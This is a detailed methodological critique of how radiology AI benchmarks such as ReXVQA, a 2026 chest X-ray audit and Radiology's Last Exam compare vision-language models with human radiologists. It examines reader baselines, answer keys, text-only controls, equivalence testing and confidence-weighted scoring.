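The first version of the paper says that the readers were residents, but it also calls them radiologists and describes their performance as expert. The version that Pal and colleagues published at the Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing 2026 calls them "senior radiology residents" in their third or fourth year. Its abstract now says that AI exceeds "human evaluation" instead of "expert human evaluation", but its introduction still says that AI "consistently exceeds expert human evaluation". The only human evidence for "consistently" comes from three residents and one set of 198 questions.

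Third- and fourth-year residents can already be good at reading chest X-rays, and it's hard to know how much better fully qualified radiologists would have done. In the Singapore mammography study, consultants scored about 6 points higher than senior residents. If the same gap applied here, a consultant counterpart to Reader 3 would be only about one question behind MedGemma. But senior and junior doctors scored almost the same in the study of 111 radiologists reading chest X-rays. ReXVQA supports a claim about these residents, but extending it to experts would require testing some.

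### What the answer key measures

GPT-4o extracted the answer key for each question from one radiologist's report. That radiologist may have known the patient's history or seen earlier X-rays or a CT scan, so the key can depend on information that isn't in the image.

Pal and colleagues checked for such problems. In an early review of 120 questions, 10.8% had more than one valid answer, 6.7% included unnecessary comparisons with earlier images, 5% needed changes to be clinically valid, and 3.3% described findings that weren't in the report. The published version gives the same percentages for 220 questions, but they correspond to whole numbers of questions only if the total is 120. The researchers then revised the prompts and removed faulty questions, and readers in the later study found two errors in 300 questions. This suggests that few of the final questions are faulty, although readers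 may not notice a wrong answer key when the answer looks plausible.

Most of the questions with several valid answers asked which finding was absent. When a report doesn't mention a finding, the finding may be absent, or the radiologist may not have thought it worth mentioning. Radiologists differ a lot in how much they write down. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, used an AI model to rewrite reference reports in different styles. Radiologists judged that 98.8% of the rewrites kept the clinical meaning intact. On one dataset, shortening the discussion of normal findings was enough to move the model CheXOne from third place to first. That study scored whole written reports, and multiple-choice questions should be less sensitive to wording, but a radiologist's reporting habits still influence which findings GPT-4o can write questions about.

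This could favor a model over a resident, because a model trained on many reports can learn what radiologists tend to write and so match this key better without seeing more in the X-ray. Pal and colleagues also report no text-only control, in which a model gets the question without the image, so it's unclear how many of these questions a model could answer from the wording alone.

### Image resolution

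The public ReXVQA images have a quarter of their original resolution. Pal and colleagues say that this preserves enough diagnostic detail, but they don't say which resolution the residents saw. If the residents also got the smaller images, the comparison was fair in that they had the same information as the model. But it measured them under worse conditions than they have at work, where they can zoom in on a full-resolution film to look for a thin pneumothorax line or a small nodule.

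The reduction probably lowers some models' scores less than it lowers people's. Janus, for example, takes images of only 384 by 384 pixels, so it couldn't have used the full detail. The effect on the residents' scores could be small, since many of the questions are about large structures such as the heart. Giving a few residents both versions of the same images would be an easy way to measure the effect.

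### Newer models

The statistical doubts about MedGemma's lead matter less for more recent models. *CARE-X* (Ranjit, Porya and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.0% on the full private test for its own chest X-ray model and 88.0% for CheXOne-R1. A model that scored 94% on the residents' questions would get 186 right, 33 more than Reader 3. That lead would be significant by McNemar's test however their mistakes overlapped, and 94% is well above the interval for the average resident.

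The doubts about the answer key would remain, and they may be larger for CARE-X. Its training included question types with nearly the same names as ReXVQA's five and rewarded correct answers, so it has probably had far more practice than the residents at working out which answers are correct under this kind of key.

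## One strong reader among three: a 2026 chest X-ray audit

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems could answer questions about a chest X-ray without seeing it. Pal and colleagues did not check how many of their questions a model could answer this way. Lotfinia and colleagues asked yes/no questions, such as whether a pneumothorax was present, and kept each question fixed while changing the image. They swapped in another patient's X-ray, covered the region where a radiologist had marked the finding, or replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. A system that reads the X-ray should change its answer when the finding disappears.

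Five of the eight systems are VLMs, two are text-only controls, and one, RAD-DINO, is an image classifier that gets no text. Among the VLMs, Microsoft's LLaVA-Med answered yes every time, even about the cat. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers, but the changes didn't match what the new X-ray showed. The other three used the image, but they kept roughly half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong.

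Lotfinia and colleagues also tested three radiologists, and they published enough detail to show what each one contributes to the human baseline.

### Three readers and two sets of cases

The readers, S.Z., L.A. and T.T.N., are board-certified radiologists and co-authors of the paper. When they did their first readings, S.Z. had six years of experience and L.A. had ten.

All three readers read a set of 80 X-rays. Every film in it showed the finding in question, so the correct answer was always yes. L.A. and T.T.N. also read a balanced set of 200, half of which showed the finding. The reference standard came from the patients' original radiology reports.

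| | 80 cases: accuracy (%) | 200 cases: accuracy (%) | 200 cases: sensitivity (%) | 200 cases: specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.Z. | 81.3 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| T.T.N. | 73.8 | 86.0 | 86 | 86 |
| L.A. | 58.8 | 82.0 | 90 | 74 |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 93.8 | 73.0 | 95 | 51 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 66.3 | 71.5 | 83 | 60 |
| Gemma 4 | 69.0 | 69.8 | 86 | 54 |
| Qwen3-VL | 45.0 | 65.0 | 73 | 57 |
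| Mistral Small 4 | 5.0 | 51.5 | 11 | 92 |
| LLaVA-Med | 100.0 | 50.8 | 100 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B (text only) | 83.8 | 50.0 | 88 | 12 |

The systems' figures for the 200 cases are calculated by adding the published differences between systems and readers to the readers' scores. The table leaves out the second text-only control, a small DeepSeek model that gave no usable answer to 26 of the 200 questions.

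On the balanced set, both radiologists beat every system, and all the differences are statistically significant. The best system is RAD-DINO, which isn't a VLM. The best VLM, MedGemma 1.5, is 10.5 points behind L.A. It is a newer version of the model that beat three residents on ReXVQA. All the systems have openly available weights, so these results don't cover the strongest proprietary models.

The ranking is very different on the 80 cases. LLaVA-Med, RAD-DINO and the text-only control all beat every radiologist, even though two of the three either ignore the image or never receive it.

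The radiologists' ranking also changes between the two sets. L.A. found the fewest abnormalities on the 80 cases but more than T.T.N. on the balanced set. Part of L.A.'s rise from 58.8% to 90% must come from easier cases, since T.T.N. also improved, but T.T.N. gained only 12 points to L.A.'s 31. L.A. may have become more willing to answer yes. On the balanced set, L.A. answered yes 116 times to T.T.N.'s 100 and had the lower specificity.

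S.Z. answered only questions whose correct answer was yes, so the high score could reflect greater skill at reading X-rays, a greater readiness to say yes, or both. S.Z.'s specificity is unknown, so S.Z. may not be the strongest reader.

### Leaving out one reader at a time

The scores on the 80 cases correspond to 65 correct answers for S.Z., 59 for T.T.N. and 47 for L.A. Their average is 57, or 71.3%. The table compares MedGemma 1.5, which got 53 right, and the text-only control, which got 67, with this average, each leave-one-out average and two other possible baselines.

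| Human baseline | Correct out of 80 | Score (%) | MedGemma 1.5 (points ahead or behind) | Text-only control (points ahead or behind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.Z. alone (best reader) | 65 | 81.3 | −15.0 | +2.5 |
| Average without L.A. | 62 | 77.5 | −11.3 | +6.3 |
| Majority answer | 61 | 76.3 | −10.0 | +7.5 |
| Average of all three | 57 | 71.3 | −5.0 | +12.5 |
| Average without T.T.N. | 56 | 70.0 | −3.8 | +13.8 |
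| Average without S.Z. | 53 | 66.3 | 0.0 | +17.5 |

With the same answers, MedGemma 1.5 would have tied exactly with the average radiologist if S.Z. had been unavailable, but would have been 11 points behind if L.A. had been unavailable.

Leaving out one of R readers changes the average by

(average − that reader's score) / (R − 1)

S.Z. is 10 points above the average, so leaving S.Z. out lowers it by 5 points. L.A. is 12.5 points below, so leaving L.A. out raises it by 6.3. The weakest reader affects this average slightly more than the strongest does. With ten readers, leaving out someone 10 points above the average would lower it by only about 1 point.

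S.Z.'s lead over T.T.N. is also uncertain. They gave different answers on 16 of the 80 cases. S.Z. was right on 11 and T.T.N. on 5, which is not a significant difference by McNemar's test. L.A. scored significantly lower than both. Two similar readers and one who missed more fit the data better than one strong reader and two ordinary ones.

To estimate how much the average would change with new readers, we can use the spread of the three scores, which gives a 95% interval of about ±28 points by the same method as for the ReXVQA residents. The leave-one-out averages don't measure this variation, and they span only 11 points, so they could easily make the result look more precise than it is.

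### Why the majority did not beat its best member

The majority answer was right on 61 cases, more than T.T.N., L.A. or the readers' average, but four fewer than S.Z.

The paper doesn't give counts of how the readers' answers overlapped, but they can be worked out from the readers' published scores, the majority's score and the agreement between each pair of readers. Only one set of whole numbers fits these figures.

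| Who was right | Cases | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 37 | right |
| S.Z. and T.T.N. | 17 | right |
| S.Z. and L.A. | 5 | right |
| T.T.N. and L.A. | 2 | right |
| S.Z. only | 6 | wrong |
| T.T.N. only | 3 | wrong |
| L.A. only | 3 | wrong |
| Nobody | 7 | wrong |

A majority vote corrects a reader who is wrong when the other two are right, and overrules a reader who is the only one right. Voting corrected 17 of L.A.'s mistakes and overruled 3 of L.A.'s correct answers. For S.Z., it corrected 2 mistakes and overruled 6 correct answers. A majority of three beats its best reader only if it corrects more of that reader's answers than it wrongly overrules.

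If the three readers made their mistakes independently, the majority vote would be expected to beat the best reader only if the other two readers' odds of being right, multiplied together, were higher than the best reader's odds. S.Z.'s odds were 65 to 15, or 4.3. T.T.N.'s were 2.8 and L.A.'s 1.4, which multiply to 4.0. So even with independent mistakes, the majority would be expected to get about 64 or 65 cases right, roughly the same as S.Z. Three readers with S.Z.'s accuracy and independent mistakes would be expected to reach 91%.

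Shared errors explain the rest of the shortfall. If the readers' mistakes were independent, fewer than two cases would be expected to be missed by all three. They all missed the same seven, and no voting rule can recover a finding that nobody reported. Some of these films may show the finding only faintly. For others, the report they were scored against may be wrong, so correct readings were counted as errors.

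Lotfinia and colleagues also report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.268. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two readers by averaging agreement over all pairs. The pairs agreed on 80%, 65% and 65% of cases, an average of 70%. The readers said yes in 171 of their 240 answers (71.25%), so chance agreement would be 0.7125² + 0.2875² = 59%. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.27.

That is low, partly because every film shows the finding, so good readers mostly say yes and chance agreement is high. S.Z. and T.T.N. agreed on 80% of these cases, but their kappa was only 0.431. L.A. and T.T.N. agreed at almost the same rate on the balanced set, with a kappa of 0.620.

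### Had the strongest reader seen the cases before?

As part of the audit, S.Z. had rated whether the regions marked on 120 X-rays contained the finding before reading the 80 cases. Those X-rays included 31 of the 80 cases, so S.Z. had already seen these 31 with the finding named and its location marked, and may have remembered some of them.

To check whether memory had helped S.Z., Lotfinia and colleagues split S.Z.'s score between the 31 familiar cases and the other 49. The 31 cases seem to have been easier for everyone. S.Z. got 87.1% of them right and 77.6% of the rest, while L.A., who had rated none of the regions, had an even larger gap, with 67.7% and 53.1%.

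Memory of particular films can't explain the gap between S.Z. and L.A., because S.Z. scored 19 points higher on the familiar cases and 24 points higher on the others.

Memory may still have had an effect. S.Z.'s gap is about 5 points smaller than L.A.'s, but with 31 and 49 cases, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 25 points. A benefit of 10 or 15 points on the familiar films would fit the data. T.T.N.'s ratings can't help settle the question because they cover the same 120 regions.

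The check also could not detect a more general effect of exposure. All 120 films in the rating task showed the finding in question, so someone who had just worked through them might expect to find abnormalities and say yes more readily to every film in the next task, familiar or not. On a set where the correct answer is always yes, this would raise the score on both groups of cases. Nothing in the data shows that this happened, but S.Z.'s high score is consistent with it.

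A simple precaution is to have readers answer the test questions before they do any other work on the images. Another is to give that work to people whose scores don't count.

### A test that a system can pass without looking

The text-only control is the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma. It was asked questions such as whether "this chest X-ray" showed a pleural effusion, with no X-ray attached. It got 67 of the 80 right, two more than S.Z.

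It did this by answering yes to 92.6% of all the questions about whether a finding was present, so its accuracy depends almost entirely on how often yes is correct. On the full pool of 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%. On 1,400 questions where the finding was present in 46.4% of cases, it scored 46.4%, the same as a system that always answers yes. On the balanced set, it scored exactly 50%.

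So the control's win over S.Z. doesn't measure skill at reading X-rays. The test had no negative cases, which rewards readers who are least careful about false alarms. S.Z. looked at each film and lost a point every time they judged a finding to be absent, whereas the control never marked a finding absent.

A control can do better than this if it has learned the patterns in a particular benchmark. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of how much models rely on images, trained a small text-only model on question-and-answer pairs with the images removed. On held-out questions from a chest radiology benchmark, this model outscored human radiologists and all the leading multimodal systems in the study. For every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) likewise argues that accuracy on the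 standard medical image benchmarks overstates visual reasoning.

An untrained control, like the one in the audit, shows how much a model can score from general knowledge and a tendency to say yes. A trained control also learns patterns in how the questions were written, such as which wrong options tend to appear, so it better estimates how much of the score can be earned without the image. A low score from an untrained control therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of such patterns.

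When a control scores close to the human baseline, comparing models with people on that test has little value. A model may beat the radiologists without using the image, so a model that loses to them may still read X-rays better than one that wins.

### Balanced accuracy

The usual remedy is to include cases without the finding and to report balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

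A system that always outputs yes has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. One that always outputs no also scores 50%, as does the text-only control, with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 12%. T.T.N. scores 86% and L.A. scores 82%.

On the 200-case set, balanced accuracy and ordinary accuracy are the same because each kind of case makes up half the total. They differ on uneven sets, such as the audit's 1,976 questions that can't be answered properly without the image. The correct answer to 1,206 of these is no, so a system that always answered no would have 61% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy. The systems that use the image had balanced accuracies of 57.4% to 66.0% on these questions, compared with 53.0% for the text-only control.

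Balanced accuracy can't be calculated on the 80 cases because they include no healthy films, which leaves specificity undefined. No statistical adjustment can fix this. The only solution is to collect more cases, as Lotfinia and colleagues did for the revised version of their paper.

Balanced accuracy gives a missed pneumothorax the same weight as a false alarm, which few doctors would accept. It also doesn't show how a reader reached the score. L.A., who scored 82%, found more abnormalities than T.T.N. but raised nearly twice as many false alarms.

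### Choosing cases by the systems' own answers

A second problem is that Lotfinia and colleagues used the systems' own answers to choose 80 cases of varying difficulty. This lowers the scores of the systems whose mistakes helped select the cases.

Suppose a model gets 80% of a large pool right, and researchers draw half of their test from its correct answers and half from its mistakes. The model will score 50% on this test, whatever its ability. A doctor who also gets 80% of the pool right, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, will still score 80% and appear much better than the model.

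The table uses the published counts to show how large the effect was. It gives each system's share of correct answers on all 452 films with a marked finding, on the 80 selected from them, and on the 100 positive films in the balanced set.

| | All 452 (%) | Selected 80 (%) | 100 positives in the balanced set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 71.9 | 45.0 | 73 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 82.5 | 66.3 | 83 |
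| MedGemma 27B (text only) | 91.8 | 83.8 | 88 |
| RAD-DINO | 95.1 | 93.8 | 95 |

Qwen3-VL loses 27 points on the selected cases and MedGemma 1.5 loses 16. Both score almost exactly the same on the balanced set's positives as on the full pool, so those films look like a fair sample.

The selected films were harder for people too. T.T.N. found 86% of abnormalities on the balanced set and 73.8% on the 80 cases. But the VLMs' scores fell more than T.T.N.'s, and the 10-point gap between MedGemma 1.5 and the majority answer on the 80 cases is probably partly due to the selection.

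The two flaws in this set bias scores in opposite directions. Including only positive cases raises the scores of systems that produce too many positive answers, while choosing cases by the systems' mistakes lowers the scores of systems that made many. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out, and for Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-Med they clearly don't.

The score also depends on how missing answers are counted. Gemma 4 gave no usable answer to 9 of the 80 questions. It got 49 right, which is 69.0% of the 71 it answered but 61.3% of all 80. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, used the lower figure, and the revised version uses the higher one.

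### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

The first version had only two readers, S.Z. and L.A., and the 80 cases. It compared each system with S.Z. and called the text-only control "statistically indistinguishable" from a board-certified radiologist in accuracy. The control scored 2.5 points higher, with a 95% interval from 10 points lower to 15 points higher.

This correctly describes a test that found no significant difference. But the interval also allows for the control being much better or considerably worse, so it can't show that the two are equal. The first version acknowledged this further down. Small studies often find no significant difference because they are small, and if that counted as a match, testing very few cases would be the easiest way to match experts. The result also depended on which radiologist was the reference, since the control was 25 points ahead of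 L.A.

The revised version uses an equivalence test instead. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they will treat as unimportant, which here is 10 points. They then test whether the data rule out a difference of at least that much between the system and the reader, whereas a standard test starts by assuming no difference.

It does this with two one-sided tests, a method used in drug research to show that two versions of a medicine deliver about the same dose. The question is whether the data rule out a system that is 10 or more points worse in one test, and 10 or more points better in the other. Both tests must succeed at the 5% level, which means the whole 90% interval for the difference must lie between −10 and +10.

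The text-only control scored 7.5 points higher than the majority answer on the 80 cases, with a standard error of 7.1. In the first test, this difference is 17.5 points (about 2.5 standard errors) above −10, so the data rule out a control that is 10 points worse. In the second test, it is only 2.5 points (about 0.35 standard errors) below +10, so the data don't rule out a control that is 10 points better. The 90% interval runs from −3.6 to +18.8. The study found neither a significant difference nor equivalence, so it was too small to tell whether the two perform alike.

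The audit had too few cases to show equivalence, whatever the result. With a standard error of 7.1 points, the 90% interval extends about 12 points on each side, so even an observed difference of zero would have failed the test. The set would have needed about 350 cases to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence between two truly equal readers.

Similarly, MedGemma 1.5 scored 10 points below the majority answer on the 80 cases. The difference is not significant, but the 90% interval runs from −20.7 to +1.3. A paper that reported only the p-value could have said that MedGemma 1.5 matched three radiologists. On the balanced set, it scored significantly lower than both T.T.N. (by 14.5 points) and L.A. (by 10.5 points).

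A difference can also be significant and still fall within the margin. On the 1,976 questions that need the image, all the systems that use it have significantly higher balanced accuracy than the text-only control. For two of them, though, the test shows that the advantage is less than 10 points, so the image helps them only a little.

The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, and 10 points is generous for comparisons with doctors. T.T.N. made 14 mistakes per 100 cases on the balanced set. A system that was 9 points worse would make 23, or about 60% more, and could still pass as equivalent in a large enough study. The margin is also more than twice the 4-point gap between T.T.N. and L.A. Halving it to 5 points would require about four times as many cases, which may be why researchers rarely choose a margin that strict.

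### When the strong reader helps to write the key

Lotfinia and colleagues also measured how often covering the marked region changed a correct yes to a no, as a sign of whether the answer depended on that part of the image. On the 80 cases, the rate was 0% for L.A., 23.1% for S.Z. and 33.9% for T.T.N. Qwen3-VL's rate of 19.4% is just above the three readers' average of 19.0%, but leaving out L.A. raises that average to 28.5%, well above the model's rate. On the balanced set, L.A.'s rate was 13.3% and T.T.N.'s was 38.4%.

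This measure depends on the accuracy of the marked regions, which S.Z. checked in the first version. S.Z. approved 58 of 120 as accurate, and one analysis used only films whose regions S.Z. had approved. S.Z.'s own rate was also the human reference. T.T.N. later rated the same regions and approved 47, but only 40 had both raters' approval. For pneumothorax, S.Z. approved 13 of 15 and T.T.N. approved 7. The choice of rater therefore affected which films counted, although the systems' rates stayed below 50% on the films S.Z. had approved.

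The yes/no answer key came from the radiology reports, not from S.Z. We can use the overlap table to calculate what the results on the 80 cases would have been if S.Z. had written the key, or if the three readers had set it by majority vote.

| | Key from the reports (%) | Key set by majority vote (%) | Key set by S.Z. (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.Z. | 81.3 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| T.T.N. | 73.8 | 90.0 | 80.0 |
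| L.A. | 58.8 | 75.0 | 65.0 |
| A system that always says yes | 100.0 | 76.3 | 81.3 |

A system that always answers yes scores almost 19 points higher than S.Z. with the key from the reports, and lower by the same amount with S.Z.'s own key, although neither the readers' answers nor the system's have changed. The majority key gives S.Z. and T.T.N. the same score, because each disagreed with the vote on eight cases. It also gives L.A. 16 more points than the key from the reports does.

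An outside answer key can also be wrong, so S.Z. may have been right about some of the 15 films where S.Z. and the report disagreed. Settling this would take CT scans or the opinions of radiologists who were not in the study.

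## Separate averages for specialists and trainees: Radiology's Last Exam

The three radiologists in the chest X-ray audit were all board-certified. When a study also includes doctors in training, a single average for everyone depends on how many of each the researchers recruited. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) averaged the two groups separately in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and the four trainees averaged 45%. The best of five VLMs, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30%.

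All eight readers together average 64%. If trainees and radiologists had each scored at the same level as they did, a group of six trainees and two radiologists would have averaged 54.5%, and a group of two trainees and six radiologists would have averaged 73.5%. The separate averages don't depend on this mix. But the paper describes its readers as ranging from first-year residents to senior radiologists, so "trainee" could cover people with very different amounts of experience.

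### Fifty hard cases

The first version of the test, RadLE v1, came out in September 2025. It has 50 cases: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Radiologists and residents from several institutions submitted cases, and two board-certified radiologists picked the final set. Readers and models saw the images without any clinical history and gave the single most specific diagnosis they could. The researchers keep the images private so that models can't train on them.

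The case selection in "Radiology's Last Exam" probably widened the gap between specialists and trainees. Datta and colleagues wanted cases that "differentiate novice from expert performance". Both selectors had to have encountered the scenario within the previous five years, and the image alone had to point to one clear diagnosis. Those rules favor people with experience like the selectors' own. A first-year resident may never have seen some of these diseases, and cases that experienced radiologists disagree on would not have qualified.

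The 38-point gap therefore applies to hard cases, and seniority can matter much less in other work, as it did on the Singapore mammograms.

### What half marks hide

An exact diagnosis earned 1 point, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The trainees' average of 45% is 22.5 points out of 50. A trainee could reach that score with 22 exact answers and one partly correct one, or with 10 exact and 25 partly correct. If only exact answers counted, the first combination would score 44% and the second 20%.

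GPT-5's 15 points could likewise come from 15 exact answers, or from 5 exact and 20 partly correct ones. In principle, GPT-5 could have given more exact diagnoses than the trainees and still scored lower. The paper doesn't give the split for any model or clinician group, so readers can't check how a stricter or more lenient rule would change the ranking.

Deciding whether an answer is partly correct also takes judgment. In one case, a foot had two abnormal connections between bones. GPT-5 identified both in its reasoning but named only one in its final answer, probably because the prompt asked for a single diagnosis. One grader could mark that answer partly correct and another could mark it wrong. Datta and colleagues used blinded graders and settled doubtful answers by consensus, but acknowledge that some subjectivity remains.

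### Averaging before testing

For each case, the researchers averaged the four radiologists' scores, the four trainees' scores and each model's scores from three runs, which gave seven averages. They used a Friedman test, which ranks the seven averages within each case, to check whether some tended to rank higher than others. They then compared the averages in pairs with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests and found that every model did significantly worse than the trainees.

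The paper does not report individual readers' scores. Four trainees who scored 43%, 44%, 46% and 47% would average 45%, and so would four who scored 20%, 35%, 50% and 75%. GPT-5, at 30%, would score below everyone in the first group but above one person in the second. Without the individual scores, nobody outside the team can compare the models with the best trainee or calculate leave-one-out averages.

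Averaging also hides disagreement within a case. If two trainees are right and two are wrong, the group scores 0.5, the same as if all four had given a partly correct answer. Radiology's Last Exam reports how consistent each model was from run to run (GPT-5's average kappa was 0.64) but not how much the readers agreed with each other, although differences between people matter at least as much for a human baseline.

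Averaging also affects the ranks, though less obviously. Suppose that four trainees and a model each get 30% of cases right, that their successes are independent, and that the model gives the same answer on every run. The trainees' average for a case is above zero whenever at least one of them is right, so it ranks above the model's score on 53% of cases and below it on 30%, although all five are equally accurate. The Friedman test uses only the ranks, so it would favor the trainees. The Wilcoxon test is less affected because it also uses the size of each difference.

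Radiology's Last Exam also reports a Friedman test statistic of 336, which is impossible because the maximum for 50 cases and seven groups is 50 × 6 = 300. The paper reports a value of 0.56 for Kendall's W, which measures how consistent the ranking is. That corresponds to a test statistic of 168, half the published figure. This would still be highly significant, so the error doesn't change the conclusion.

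### Do the confidence intervals include reader variance?

Radiology's Last Exam reports 95% Wilson intervals of 75% to 90% for the radiologists and 39% to 52% for the trainees. The Wilson formula estimates the uncertainty in a share of yes-or-no results, but it doesn't account for reader variance.

It is also unclear how the researchers applied the formula. For 50 yes-or-no results averaging 45%, the formula gives an interval of 32% to 59%, twice as wide as the published one. If the trainees' 200 answers count as independent results, it gives 38% to 52%, which is close. But the same method gives the radiologists 77% to 88%, narrower than their published interval. Datta and colleagues say that having only four readers in each group limits what the study can show about variation.

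The individual scores are missing, but we can calculate how similar the readers' scores would have to be for each claim to hold beyond these readers. With four readers, the 95% interval for their average extends about 1.6 standard deviations of their scores on each side, counting only the uncertainty from the choice of readers.

GPT-5 scored 53 points below the radiologists. The interval would reach GPT-5's score only if the radiologists' standard deviation were at least about 33 points. The largest standard deviation possible for four scores that average 83% is 34 points, which would take three perfect scores and one of 32%. So the finding that GPT-5 did worse than board-certified radiologists on cases like these is very secure.

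The comparison with trainees is weaker. GPT-5 scored 15 points below them, which is outside the interval only if the standard deviation of their scores was below about 9.4 points. Four residents might score that similarly if they were all at the same stage of training, but might not if one was in their first year and the other three were about to take their board exams.

The boundary between specialists and trainees is also somewhat arbitrary, since a trainee can become a specialist by passing an exam. Publishing the eight readers' individual scores and years of training would show whether performance rises steadily with experience or jumps between the groups. It would also show whether the best trainee scored at least as high as the weakest specialist.

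### Did Gemini 3 Pro pass the trainees?

Two months later, the same team tested Gemini 3 Pro, a new Google model. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 51% in one run through a web interface. Three runs through the API, the connection that software developers use, scored 29.5, 26 and 30 points out of 50, an average of 57%. According to the announcement, Gemini 3 Pro is the first general-purpose AI model to outperform radiology trainees on the test. It still scored far below the radiologists.

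The team used the same cases, prompt and grading rules as before, so Gemini 3 Pro clearly did much better than GPT-5. Its lead over the trainees is less certain. It scored 51%, or 25.5 points, and the average trainee scored 22.5 points, so three fewer exact diagnoses would have erased the lead. The announcement gives no interval for this difference.

The choice of trainees also matters. A 6-point lead would fall outside the 95% interval for the trainees' average only if the standard deviation of their scores were below about 3.8 points. Even equally skilled trainees would probably differ by more than that by chance on 50 cases. The API average leads by 12 points, which raises the limit to 7.5.

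### Two different averages for the trainees

The original paper also contains figures that don't fit the 45%. It breaks down each group's results by type of image. The average of these scores, weighted by how many of the 50 cases are of each type, should match the group's overall score, apart from small rounding errors.

| | CT, 24 cases (%) | MRI, 13 cases (%) | X-ray, 13 cases (%) | Implied overall (%) | Published overall (%) |
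|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 79 | 98 | 89 | 86.5 | 83 |
| Trainees | 57 | 58 | 53 | 56.2 | 45 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 45 | 31 | 30.3 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 35 | 22 | 28.7 | 29 |
| OpenAI o3 | 19 | 33 | 22 | 23.4 | 23 |
| Grok-4 | 8 | 23 | 8 | 11.9 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.3 | 1 |

Averaging the scores for each image type, weighted by number of cases, reproduces the published totals for all five models. The same calculation gives averages 3.5 points above the published total for radiologists and 11 points above it for trainees. Wrong case counts can't explain the trainees' difference, because they scored at least 53% on every image type and their published total is lower than that.

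The paper also divides the same 50 cases by body system. The trainees' scores range from 52% to 59% and imply an overall score of about 55%, while the radiologists' scores imply 84%. Two breakdowns of the same answers should give the same overall score, but the radiologists' overall scores differ by almost 3 points. The number of cases per body system also differs between tables, with 10 pediatric cases in one and 6 in another.

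The graders may have treated partly correct answers differently in the breakdowns. Giving those answers full marks there and half marks overall would fit the trainees' figures if about 22% of their answers were partly correct. But the models' scores should then also have gone up, unless the researchers handled the models and the people differently. More simply, some of the figures may come from an earlier version of the data.

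The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the November announcement repeats the 45% without mentioning it. Ashoka University's profile of the project's lead researcher, *Suvrankar Datta*, lists RadLE v1 only as a preprint, with no journal version that might have corrected the figures. The published numbers don't show which average is right.

The claim about Gemini 3 Pro depends on the answer. The table below shows how far the model scored above or below each possible human baseline.

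| Human baseline | Score (%) | Gemini 3 Pro, single web run (points) | Gemini 3 Pro, average of three API runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83 | −32 | −26 |
| All eight readers | 64 | −13 | −7 |
| Trainees, implied by image type | 56 | −5 | +1 |
| Trainees, implied by body system | 55 | −4 | +2 |
| Trainees, published overall score | 45 | +6 | +12 |

If the trainees averaged 55% or 56%, the 51% in the announcement's headline claim was below their average, and the three API runs were close to it, with one below and two slightly above. By July 2026, when the next version of the test came out, news coverage was repeating the claim that Gemini 3 Pro had surpassed resident radiologists.

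### RadLE 2.0 and points for confidence

RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases and tests 16 models. Its main score depends on whether each answer is right and how confident it is. In an interview with ReachMD, a media platform for doctors, Datta said the team made this change because models gave wrong diagnoses with great confidence, whereas an unsure doctor can look something up or ask a colleague.

Readers and models can either say "I don't know", which scores zero, or give an answer and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 4. A correct answer earns points based on that confidence, and a wrong answer loses the same number. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the human experts scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

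The maximum of 2,000 is 10 points per case, so a right answer at full confidence must be worth 10. Datta described the rule as multiplying a confidence rating of 0 to 4 by plus or minus one, which would give a maximum of only 800. The published scores must therefore use different weights.

Suppose a model and a doctor each diagnose 100 of the 200 cases correctly with full confidence, so both have a raw accuracy of 50%. The model gets the other 100 wrong, also with full confidence, so its points cancel out and it scores 0, while the doctor answers "I don't know" to the other 100 and scores 1,000.

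The experts' 988.7 points could therefore reflect very different levels of accuracy. A reader who was always fully confident would need to get about 75% of cases right to reach that score, while one who said "I don't know" whenever their answer would have been wrong would need only about 50%.

The Decoder describes the best models as nearly level with the human experts on raw accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro, not Claude Fable 5, was the most accurate. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on a third index, which measures how well a model recognizes which cases to refer to a specialist. Depending on the index, the same test can support the claim that AI has almost caught up with radiologists or that it is 231 points behind them.

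Raw accuracy may also make the experts look worse than they are. If "I don't know" counts as a miss, a doctor who uses it loses the cases that a guess would have got right. For example, a radiologist who says "I don't know" to 60 of 200 cases, but would have guessed a third of them correctly, loses 20 correct answers, or 10 percentage points. A model that always guesses avoids this loss. To compare diagnostic knowledge alone, researchers could ask everyone for a best guess on every case and record confidence separately.

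### What the confidence rule rewards

The rule does reward people for recognizing when they are probably wrong, but it doesn't reward them for reporting exactly how sure they are. If a reader has a probability p of being right and the chosen confidence level is worth w points, the expected score is

p × w − (1 − p) × w = (2p − 1) × w

The expected score is highest with the largest possible w if p is above 50%, and with "I don't know" if p is below 50%. A doctor who wants the highest score should therefore never choose a middle level. For example, a doctor who is 60% sure can expect 2 points from claiming full confidence, but only 1 from choosing a level worth 5.

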